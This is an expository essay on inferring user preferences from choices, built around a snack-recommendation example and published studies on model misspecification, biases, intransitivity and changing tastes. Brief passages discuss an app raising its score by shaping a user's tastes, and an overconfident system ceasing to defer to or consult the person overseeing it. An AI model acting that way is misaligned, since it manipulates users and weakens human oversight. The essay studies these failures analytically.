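*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) shows that some decisions reveal much more about a person's preferences than others. In their setup, a person sees some evidence and chooses one of two actions without knowing which is right. The system knows how likely each action is to be right given the evidence, and tries to infer how the person weighs the two possible mistakes. One of their examples is an emergency doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack.

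A smaller example is a user who finds a yoghurt past its date. Throwing away a good yoghurt is a loss of c, and eating a bad one is a loss of 1 − c. If the yoghurt is bad with probability q, throwing it away has an expected loss of (1 − q)c and eating it has an expected loss of q(1 − c). The user should therefore throw it away whenever q is at least c. If the user throws out yoghurts with a risk above 20 per cent and eats the rest, c is 0.2, so for this user eating a bad yoghurt is four times as bad as wasting a good one.

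The system only has to find c, the level of risk at which the user's decision changes. Laidlaw and Russell prove that log(2/δ)/(pε) decisions are enough to estimate c to within ε with probability 1 − δ, where p measures how often the risk falls close to c. If every level of risk is equally common, 74 decisions locate c to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. If every yoghurt is obviously fresh or obviously mouldy, no number of decisions will locate c, because everyone makes the same choices whatever their value of c.

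They also allow for some kinds of imperfect decision-maker. Suppose the user looks only at the date and never smells the yoghurt. If the system knows this, it can calculate the risk from the date alone, and the number of decisions required stays the same. If it doesn't know which evidence the user ignores, it may still recover c if further technical conditions hold, but the number of decisions required grows with 1/ε². The system has to know what form the user's mistakes can take. Assuming only that the user comes close to the best decisions isn't enough, even with unlimited data.

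The method avoids the problem of the minimiser by assuming that a correct decision is always better than an incorrect one. That seems safe for heart attacks and bad yoghurt. The method also assumes that the person minimises expected loss and that the system knows the true risks. Suppose the user's c is 0.2, but they think that every risk is twice as large as it is. They will throw away yoghurts with a real risk of 10 per cent or more, and the system will infer that eating a bad yoghurt is nine times as bad as wasting a good one. A user who judged the risks accurately and really was that averse to bad yoghurt would make the same decisions. Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that people may not follow expected utility theory and that systems rarely know the true risks.

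For a snack app, the method has a more basic limit. Somebody can check whether a yoghurt has gone bad, but the correct choice between a fresh apple and a fresh chocolate bar depends on what the user values, which is what the app is trying to find out.

### Asking the user, and setting known tasks

The simplest response to these problems is to ask the user what they prefer. Suppose a user takes chocolate on eight afternoons and an apple on two, then says they would rather be eating apples. Under the two hypotheses of the earlier example, the choices give odds of 4,096 to 1 that the user favours chocolate. If the user's statements are right nine times in ten, this statement lowers the odds to 455 to 1. The statement would have to be about 99.98 per cent reliable to change the conclusion.

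The app could also allow a 30 per cent chance that the picks come from a habit. The habit is equally likely to favour either snack and produces the same 80 per cent rate, but has nothing to do with the user's taste. The choices alone then give odds of 5.7 to 1 for chocolate, and a million more in the same proportion would leave those odds unchanged. Adding the statement changes the odds to 1.6 to 1 for the apple. So the app's conclusion depends on the 30 per cent, and the designer can't learn from the choices whether that figure is right.

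In the discussion below *What is ambitious value learning?*, a commenter proposes relying more on statements. The system would first learn how people want their lives to go while they are still working out their values, and then learn their full utility function only from lives of that kind. Shah replies that this too contains a model of human mistakes, in which people may be mistaken in anything they do except saying how they want their lives to go. He thinks this is better than most such models and could work, but that people might, for example, ask for freedom from manipulation when they would be better off letting an AI system argue with them about their values. The commenter agrees that he is almost certainly mistaken about how he wants his own life to go.

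Another commenter points out that brain data raise the same issue. A scan that shows strong activity when the user sees chocolate doesn't show whether the activity reflects a craving or a considered preference, so someone has to decide how to interpret it.

One can also study the user's mistakes on tasks with a known goal. An app could pay the user a pound each time they find the snack with the most protein. If the user picks the left-hand snack too often, the app can measure that bias and correct for it when the user chooses freely. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a related method in a paper that was then under review. The method learned a model of the planner in this supervised way, and also assumed that the planner was close to noisily rational.

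In this task, a minimiser who wants money would presumably pick the snack with the least protein, but one who dislikes money would earn as much as an ordinary user. The task rules out the second kind only if the designer assumes that people want the money, which is reasonable but still an assumption about values. The method must also assume that the user makes the same kinds of mistake in both settings. How well someone finds the protein content on a label is unlikely to show how they choose when tempted by chocolate.

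### A joint prior over preferences and choice rules

To learn human preferences from observed choices, a system needs an assumption that connects behaviour to preferences, which the forum post *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* calls a bridging law. A prior over preferences doesn't specify how an observed choice should change it. The post therefore argues that trying to avoid commitments by starting with a broad prior and updating it as evidence arrives leaves out almost the whole problem.

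The post's main example is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework in which a person and an AI system share the same reward function but only the person knows it. Under the usual bridging law, the person knows their true reward function and pursues it with some random noise. A system that relied on this law might give someone heroin, observe that they asked for more, and conclude that they wanted it. According to the post, a better law would be that people have an imperfect idea of their true reward function and are biased. This is true but too vague to use until someone specifies how the idea is imperfect and what the biases are.

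In the comments, Shah disputes part of the heroin example, arguing that a system that correctly solves the cooperative game treats the reward function as fixed, so it can't deliberately steer its learning towards rewards that are easy to satisfy. It could still conclude from a wrong bridging law that the person loves heroin. The author replies that the system wouldn't classify any of this as rigging, because under its bridging law, the person's requests reveal what they want.

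The post's answer is a joint prior over possible reward functions and possible ways of behaving. In the terms used here, it is a prior over pairs of a utility function u and a choice rule r, and it gives the likelihood that a value learner needs:

P(choices | u) = the sum over r of P(choices | u, r) × P(r | u)

Armstrong and Mindermann note, about their own version of this equation, that the left-hand side is undefined without a prior over rules. TrueSkill's prior gives all its weight to the noisy maximiser. A more cautious designer could give some weight to habit, hyperbolic discounting and position bias, and let P(r | u) allow for connections between rules and utilities, such as people being more impulsive about snacks they especially enjoy. After that, the designer would need only ordinary Bayesian updating.

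According to the post, such a joint prior is essentially the same as the assumptions needed to get around the Occam's razor result. It forces the designer to write those assumptions down, though it doesn't give the system a way to discover them. A designer who has written "30 per cent chance of habit" can change the figure to 10 or 50 and see whether the app still recommends the apple. The prior may not have to be exactly right. In his discussion of stated preferences, Shah allows that a system with a wrong model of mistakes might still infer a utility function close enough to the true one for things to go very well.

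A contribution to another forum thread, *Formalize the meaning of “a value system for a physicalist agent”*, suggests that the system consider a class of priors and models of irrationality instead of committing to one, and choose actions that guarantee some benefit under all of them. Suppose the class contains the noisy maximiser, the hyperbolic discounter and the user who forecasts badly. These models imply different rankings of apples and chocolate, but if they all imply that the user prefers both to liquorice, the app can safely stop serving liquorice. If the designer adds the minimiser to the class, even this conclusion no longer holds.

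## Biased choices, missing features and acting on the estimate

Most systems use a single choice rule, and that rule is always somewhat wrong. A model is misspecified when its assumptions exclude the process that produced the data. Applying Bayes' rule to such a model still produces the usual output, with a mean for each utility and a variance that shrinks as choices accumulate.

### A confident wrong answer

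Suppose option B is truly better for the user than option A by one point, so the gap u(A) − u(B) is −1. The app displays A more attractively, which adds 1.2 to the user's valuation of A when they choose. The model has no term for the display, and β² = 1. The user's choices follow a gap of −1 + 1.2 = 0.2, so they take A with probability Φ(0.2/√2), or 55.6 per cent.

At that rate, each choice adds φ(0.141)²/(2 × 0.556 × 0.444) = 0.316 to the precision of the estimated gap (precision is one divided by the variance). After 400 choices the precision is about 126, so the standard deviation is 0.089. In a typical run, exact Bayesian inference therefore gives a posterior near N(0.2, 0.09²). This posterior gives a probability of nearly 99 per cent that A is better, but its mean is more than 13 standard deviations from the true gap. Another 1,200 choices would halve the standard deviation and increase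 that distance to 27 standard deviations.

*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves the general result that, under technical conditions, the posterior concentrates around the parameter values whose predictions are closest to the true distribution in Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (Bochkina, 2022) calls the closest value the "best" parameter and notes that it may differ from the parameter of interest. Here the best parameter is 0.2 and the parameter of interest is −1.

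A gap of 0.2 predicts the choices perfectly, so the model is correct as a description of choices. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (Brunel, 2026) proves that in this situation the posterior approaches a normal curve centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate. The proof requires the log-likelihood and the log of the prior to be concave, which holds for Thurstone's model with a Gaussian prior. It applies equally whether the 0.2 is all taste or partly display.

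The variance can also misstate the uncertainty in the 0.2 itself. Suppose the user makes a fresh decision only every fourth afternoon and repeats it for the next three. The 400 choices then contain only 100 fresh decisions, and the estimate would have a standard deviation of 0.18 across such records, but the model's standard deviation is still 0.09. Bochkina gives the general formula for the estimate's actual variance, D⁻¹VD⁻¹, where V is the variance of the slope of the log-likelihood and D is its average curvature. The Bayesian posterior uses D⁻¹ alone, which is right only if V equals D, and in this example V is four times D.

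A user who deliberately balances the two snacks over each week causes the opposite error, because the tally then varies less than it would if the choices were independent. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) finds that the resulting intervals can be too narrow or too wide, and Kleijn and van der Vaart, in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, conclude that such intervals are not valid confidence sets. Correcting the variance gives an accurate measure of uncertainty about the best-fitting parameter, but the true gap of −1 would still be almost seven standard deviations from the estimate.

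Refitting the noise level doesn't solve the problem either. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) tried this on simulated people with systematic biases, using a logistic choice rule. Estimating each person's noise level was useful, but tuning it could not always capture the bias. It would not help in the display example, because the user takes A more than half the time, which implies that A has the higher utility for every positive β.

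*Human irrationality* (2021) found that treating a simulated person as noisily rational when they had some other bias hurt the inference far more than differences between biases did. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for the only reward they can see. A system that assumes they can see everything infers that the reward they passed up can't be much better.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask how errors in the choice model carry over to the inferred rewards. They first prove that for any data set with continuous actions, one can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes and whose rewards are nevertheless far from the inferred ones. This person deviates from the model at precisely the actions in the data, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice. Their second result is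 more encouraging. If the log-probability of every choice curves downwards in the reward parameters by at least c, under both the true and the assumed model, then

expected squared error ≤ (2/c) × the average divergence between the true and assumed choice probabilities.

In the display example the divergence is 0.23. For gaps between −1 and 1, c is about 0.11, so the bound allows an error of 2.1, which is wider than the whole range. If the display effect were only 0.12, the bound would be 0.14, and the system would certainly get the order right. Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in small simulated worlds and a lunar-landing game, including one test with human demonstrations. This is a good argument for improving choice models, since a small error in the model usually does little harm, though a bias as large as the differences between the options can still reverse their order.

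### Features that stand out

A display effect always favours the same item, but other departures depend on which two items the user is comparing. Suppose a user gives sweetness, juiciness and freshness a weight of 1 each. A piece of fudge scores 1 higher than a pear on sweetness and 0.7 lower on each of the other two, so the pear is better by 0.4. But a user in a hurry may look only at the feature on which the two differ most, which here is sweetness. With β = 1, that user takes the fudge 76 per cent of the time.

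*Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* (Bower and Balzano, 2020) applies the Bradley–Terry rule to only the t features that differ most between the two items in a pair, while the true ranking uses all the features. In a simulation with 100 items and 10 features, simulated people compared each pair on a single feature. The standard model, which assumes that people weigh every feature, did not estimate the weights any better as the data grew to 51,200 comparisons.

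Their real data came from an earlier study in which people judged which of two US legislative districts had the more compact shape. Everyone judged district A more compact than B, and 67 per cent judged B more compact than C. If people shared one utility for each district, everyone should also have judged A more compact than C, but only 70 per cent did. Of 48 such triplets, 17 were inconsistent with shared utilities in this way, though none formed a cycle, with A over B, B over C and C over A. People also tended to reverse the order of four of the 20 pairs that appeared in both the two-district comparisons and the longer rankings.

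Bower and Balzano fitted both models to the pairwise judgements and compared the resulting rankings with those people gave for longer lists. The salience model agreed better with people's rankings on six of the seven test sets. On one of them its rank correlation was 0.42, against 0.06 for the standard model. On a data set about shoes, where people judged qualities such as sportiness, it did no better than the standard model.

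The repair therefore helps with some kinds of question, and the designer can choose t with held-out data. But the data can't show that the ranking by all features is the one that matters, because the user who looks only at sweetness may care about nothing else.

### Choices that go in a circle

Suppose a user takes the apple over the chocolate, the chocolate over the crisps and the crisps over the apple, each 70 per cent of the time. No utility function fits these choices. If the app shows the three pairs equally often, the best fit gives all three snacks the same utility, which implies that the user doesn't mind which they get. The system's uncertainty about this estimate shrinks as it records more choices.

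If 80 per cent of the comparisons are between the apple and the chocolate, the best fit ranks the apple first, the crisps second and the chocolate last. It also predicts that the crisps will beat the chocolate 58 per cent of the time, when they actually win only 30 per cent of the time. The app's ranking therefore depends on how often it shows each pair.

*Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (Lee and Chen, 2026) drops the requirement of a ranking. It gives every pair of players its own number m, with m(A, B) = −m(B, A), and applies the logistic curve to m to get the probability that one beats the other. Nearly 2,000 players would give far too many free numbers, so the method penalises tables of m that can't be built from a few underlying patterns.

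They tested this on professional matches in the strategy game StarCraft II, where the choice of units makes some styles of play strong against one opponent and weak against another. Their model predicted 76.6 per cent of results correctly, compared with 71.3 per cent for Bradley–Terry. According to the fitted model, 70 per cent of sets of three players violate the assumption of a consistent ranking, though this includes milder failures as well as full circles. On men's professional tennis, Bradley–Terry was slightly better, at 65.8 per cent compared with 65.2.

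These are contests between players, so they are weak evidence of how often one person's preferences are circular. They are still a reason to try both models before trusting a single scale. A value learner that finds circular preferences predicts choices better, but it no longer has a highest utility to aim for. Lee and Chen propose instead scoring each item by its average chance of beating the others in a chosen set. By this score, the three snacks in the example above tie. Adding a cereal bar that loses to the apple but beats the other two puts the apple ahead of the chocolate, even though the user feels the same about both as before.

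### Features and circumstances missing from the data

When an item's description omits a feature, the weights on recorded features that correlate with it absorb its effect. Suppose a user mildly dislikes sweetness, with a weight of −0.5, and values each pound saved at 1. In their canteen, each extra unit of sweetness comes with a price one pound lower. If the app records sweetness but not price, it learns a weight of +0.5 for sweetness. It predicts the user's choices very well until the employer makes all snacks free. It then serves sweet snacks such as fudge, although the user would now prefer less sweet ones.

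The system may also lack information about the occasion of a choice. Suppose a user goes to the gym on half of all days, and an energy bar is worth 10 points to them on those days and nothing on the others. An apple is always worth 4 and crisps are always worth 3. The energy bar has the highest average utility, at 5. But the user picks it over each of the other two only half the time, and always picks the apple over the crisps, so a system that has no data on gym visits ranks the apple first.

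In *Preference Learning in Alignment*, a talk on joint work, Hadfield-Menell (2023) explains that when a relevant circumstance is hidden, ordinary preference learning ranks items by their Borda count, a voting measure that scores each candidate by how many of the others it beats. This measure ignores how much an item wins by, so the resulting order doesn't always match the order of average utilities. He adds that annotators who understand this have an incentive to misreport their preferences to sway the result.

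His group addresses this by learning a distribution of utilities for each item instead of a single number. An item that people value very differently on different occasions gets a large variance, which is a sign to the designer that something is missing. The group tested this on a data set for training chatbots that mixes judgements of helpfulness with judgements of harmlessness. The model was not given labels to distinguish the two. The learned variance was higher for responses to "jailbreaks", prompts that set helpfulness against harmlessness.

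For the energy bar, this would show that the user's valuation varies, but not why. Recording the gym days is better still, because the app could then serve the bar on those days and the apple on the others. This would average 7 points, more than any fixed choice can give.

### Several priorities in one person

Some inconsistency remains even when the description is complete, because people can be torn. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Bailey Flanigan and Michelle Si model a person as having several priorities, each with its own ranking. A forced comparison hides both conflict, where strong priorities favor different options, and indifference, where no priority has much bearing on the choice.

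The simulated people had five priorities and answered normally unless conflicted or indifferent. In those cases, some chose at random, some followed their most important priority, and some favoured the option that resembled them. The learner assumed that every answer was an ordinary noisy choice.

| How people settled undecided cases | Average loss of utility | Loss on the worst possible decision |
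|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.5% | 21% |
| Most important priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Resemblance to themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The losses are measured as shares of the utility at stake. The estimated weights were off by 14 to 24 per cent of the largest possible error, so good decisions on average do not require accurate weights. The wrong weights matter in the worst decisions, and a widely deployed system will eventually make some of them.

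Flanigan and Si suggest letting people say they can't decide. With a moderate amount of indecision, a learner that used these answers reduced its total error in the weights to below 0.05 after about 25 questions. A learner that forced choices still had an error of 0.16 after 100 questions, even though its simulated people behaved exactly as it assumed. It hardly mattered whether people distinguished conflict from indifference. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might overuse the option to avoid thinking. The learner also chose its own questions, which probably increased the benefit.

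TrueSkill's draw margin already allows a "no preference" answer, but TrueSkill always treats it as a near tie. Suppose one job offer is better on pay by 10 points and the other is better for family life by 7. In Flanigan and Si's model, a person may be undecided because the difference of 3 is small compared with the combined 17 points. With the margin of 0.74 from the earlier example, TrueSkill would infer that the difference is probably close to zero.

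Some priorities never show up in comparisons of single cases. For example, a person may want a policy to spread its burdens fairly across groups, and whether one decision is fair then depends on all the others. Flanigan and Si prove that such comparisons can't reveal the most extreme priorities of this kind, even to a learner that knows they might exist. They suggest asking people directly what their priorities are and using the answers to interpret the comparisons.

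### Tastes that change

Winn recounts that when TrueSkill was being tested, some players' ratings stayed low even as they practised and improved. To reproduce the fault, he simulated 100 players, one of whom, Elliot, improved in steps. The estimate of Elliot's skill lagged behind his true skill, and its standard deviation was too small to cover the difference.

The remedy is to add a little variance before each game:

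σ² becomes σ² + τ²

This represents a random change in skill since the last game, with mean zero and standard deviation τ. In Winn's simulation, the revised model followed Elliot's skill much more closely.

Suppose a user's choices between two snacks have followed a utility gap of 0.2 for 400 afternoons, and then the user's taste reverses and the gap becomes −0.2. A model without drift averages over the whole record, so its estimate takes about 400 more choices to return to zero. If the model allows the gap to drift by 0.1 between choices, the estimate returns to zero after about a dozen. But its standard deviation then never falls below about 0.42, so even when a user has a steady gap of 0.2, the app assigns a probability of only about 68 per cent to the preferred snack being the better one.

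A drift term can't distinguish between the reasons a user's choices change. The user's taste may have changed because they grew tired of apples, a colleague's new chocolate poster may have biased them, or they may have learned, with no change in taste, that a new bar tastes worse than it looks. The model also assumes that changes follow no trend or seasonal pattern, so its estimate lags each year when the user starts to want hot chocolate in winter.

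Allowing for drift also happens to reduce overconfidence. In the display example, the mean would stay near 0.2, but the true gap of −1 would be about three standard deviations away instead of 13.

### Whether there is one utility function to find

All these repairs assume that the user has a utility function, perhaps a changing one, behind the distorted choices. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt this. They describe a person who could stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty or move to one that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may prefer neither option and still not regard them as equally good. Someone who was exactly indifferent would move for an extra ten pounds a month, but this person probably wouldn't. A utility function can't represent this lack of a ranking, because it gives each option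 a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people show incomplete preferences of this kind.

They also argue that people construct preferences from reasons. A record that a user took the apple doesn't show whether the user wanted to eat healthily, save money or impress a colleague who was watching, and each reason implies something different about which other snacks the user would want. They propose modelling decisions in stages. A person evaluates the options by separate standards, weighs those standards against each other where possible, and then decides. They would have AI assistants in general follow standards suited to the assistant's role, negotiated by the people affected, instead of aiming to satisfy preferences.

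Defenders of utility models can reply that any preferences that obey certain axioms of rationality have a utility function, and that a system that must act needs a compact guide to cases it hasn't seen. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept the second point and want any alternative to be compact too. An app that serves one of two snacks has also traded the user's values off against each other, even if it never wrote the trade-off down. And approximate models often work. Hong and colleagues' bound shows that small errors stay small under its conditions, and Flanigan and Si's forced learner lost at most 2.6 per cent on average with people who were often undecided.

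The defenders seem right about snacks, where a wrong trade-off does little harm and the average is what matters. The critics have the better case for a decision like emigration, where one bad outcome can matter more than a good average and a person may reasonably resent having a number settle the question.

### Choosing the item with the highest estimate

Suppose the app adopts a utility model and recommends the snack with the highest posterior mean. This is the best policy for a single recommendation if the prior and the choice model are correct. When a correct model gives a snack a posterior mean of 3, the true utility is 3 on average, even when 3 is the highest mean in the catalogue. The prior has already pulled down estimates raised by a few lucky choices.

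When the model is wrong, the item with the highest estimate tends to be one that the model overestimates. Suppose the true utilities of 500 snacks have mean 0 and variance 1, and each snack's packaging adds an independent effect with the same distribution. After unlimited choices, the app's utility estimate for each snack equals the sum of the two. The highest estimate averages 4.3, but half of that is packaging on average, so the user gains about 2.1. The snack with the highest true utility would have given 3.0. With 10 snacks the average overestimate is only 1.1, so a larger selection makes the problem worse. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. A prior that is too wide has a similar effect, because it does too little to lower estimates that are high by chance.

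Penalising uncertainty guards against thin evidence but not against a bias that more data can't remove. Winn explains that Xbox leaderboards show each player's mean minus three standard deviations, so a newcomer can't reach the top with a few wins. The same rule would stop the app from recommending a snack after only a few choices. In the display example, A's lead minus three standard deviations rises from −0.07 after 400 choices to +0.07 after 1,600, even though the bias remains.

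Items unlike any the user has compared are especially risky. Suppose the user's true utility for sweetness s is 2s − s², which peaks at s = 1, and the app has seen 400 choices between snacks with s = 0 and s = 1. A linear model learns a weight of 1.0 with a standard deviation of about 0.1. For a syrup with s = 3, it predicts a lead of 3.0 over the plain snack, with a standard deviation of about 0.3, but the true difference is −3. The syrup also has the highest estimate in the catalogue, so the app will recommend it. A Gaussian process would fall back towards its prior here, and a cautious app could ask about a snack slightly sweeter than s = 1 before recommending the syrup.

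### Recommendations that change the next choice

A recommendation often influences the choice that the app then learns from. Suppose B is truly better than A by 0.3, and the "recommended" label adds 1.2 to the valuation of whichever snack has it. If the app starts by recommending A, the user takes A 74 per cent of the time. If it starts with B, the user takes B 86 per cent of the time. In both cases, the choices appear to confirm the app's recommendation.

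The app can separate the label's effect from the user's preference by choosing at random which snack to recommend on some afternoons and including the label as a feature. The inferred gap is then 0.9 when A has the label and −1.5 when B has it. The average of these, −0.3, is the true gap, and half their difference, 1.2, is the label's effect.

The experiment doesn't show what the app should do if months of recommending chocolate have made the user fonder of it. The new taste is real, and the app helped create it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that it is unclear what it means to align a system with a person's preferences once those preferences change. If the app counts only the user's latest taste, it can raise its score by making the user easier to please.

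### Asking when unsure

As a safeguard, a system that is unsure what the user wants can ask, or let the user overrule it. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) analyse this as a game in which the system can act, do nothing or defer to a person, who then lets it proceed or switches it off. They trace the idea to earlier work by Hadfield-Menell and others, who found that a system has less reason to defer if it is too certain of what the person wants and knows the person to be irrational. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a system always stays under the supervision of a fully rational person, but stays under that of a boundedly rational person only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about the person's utility.

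The display example shows how that uncertainty can run out. Suppose the app will serve A by default but can first ask the user which option is really better. It values a correct answer at the expected loss from serving A, calculated with the same formula it uses to choose questions. That value falls if the user might answer wrongly, and above a certain error rate the app calculates that serving A without asking is better. The table shows a typical run in which both options start with a variance of 1.

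| Choices observed | Belief that A is better | Value of a correct answer | Error rate above which the app won't ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.56 | 50% |
| 10 | 63% | 0.13 | 30% |
| 100 | 87% | 0.012 | 5% |
| 400 | 99% | 0.0004 | 0.2% |

B is better than A by a full point, so a correct answer is worth 1 whenever the app would otherwise serve A. After 400 choices the app estimates that value at 0.0004, so even a slight inconvenience from asking outweighs it. The app models its uncertainty, which Benavoli and colleagues present as necessary, but this is not sufficient. The variance covers only what the model treats as unknown, and the model treats the effect of the display as known to be zero.

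Forced comparisons add to the problem. Benavoli and colleagues show that people forced to choose between options they can't compare sometimes reverse their choices, which makes them look less rational than they are. The system then overestimates their error rate and has less reason to consult them.

The designer can preserve some uncertainty by including the display's effect in the model as an unknown with mean 0 and variance 1. After 400 choices, the app can estimate the sum of the taste gap and the display effect closely, at about 0.2, but its estimate of the taste gap alone has a mean of 0.13 and a standard deviation of 0.82. The estimated probability that A is better is 56 per cent and the expected gain from a correct answer is 0.26, so the app will ask any user whose error rate is below 40 per cent. Further choices of the same kind barely change these figures, so asking remains worthwhile.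 The user may find the questions tiresome, and an answer helps only if the display doesn't influence it too. The method protects the user only from biases that the designer thought to include.
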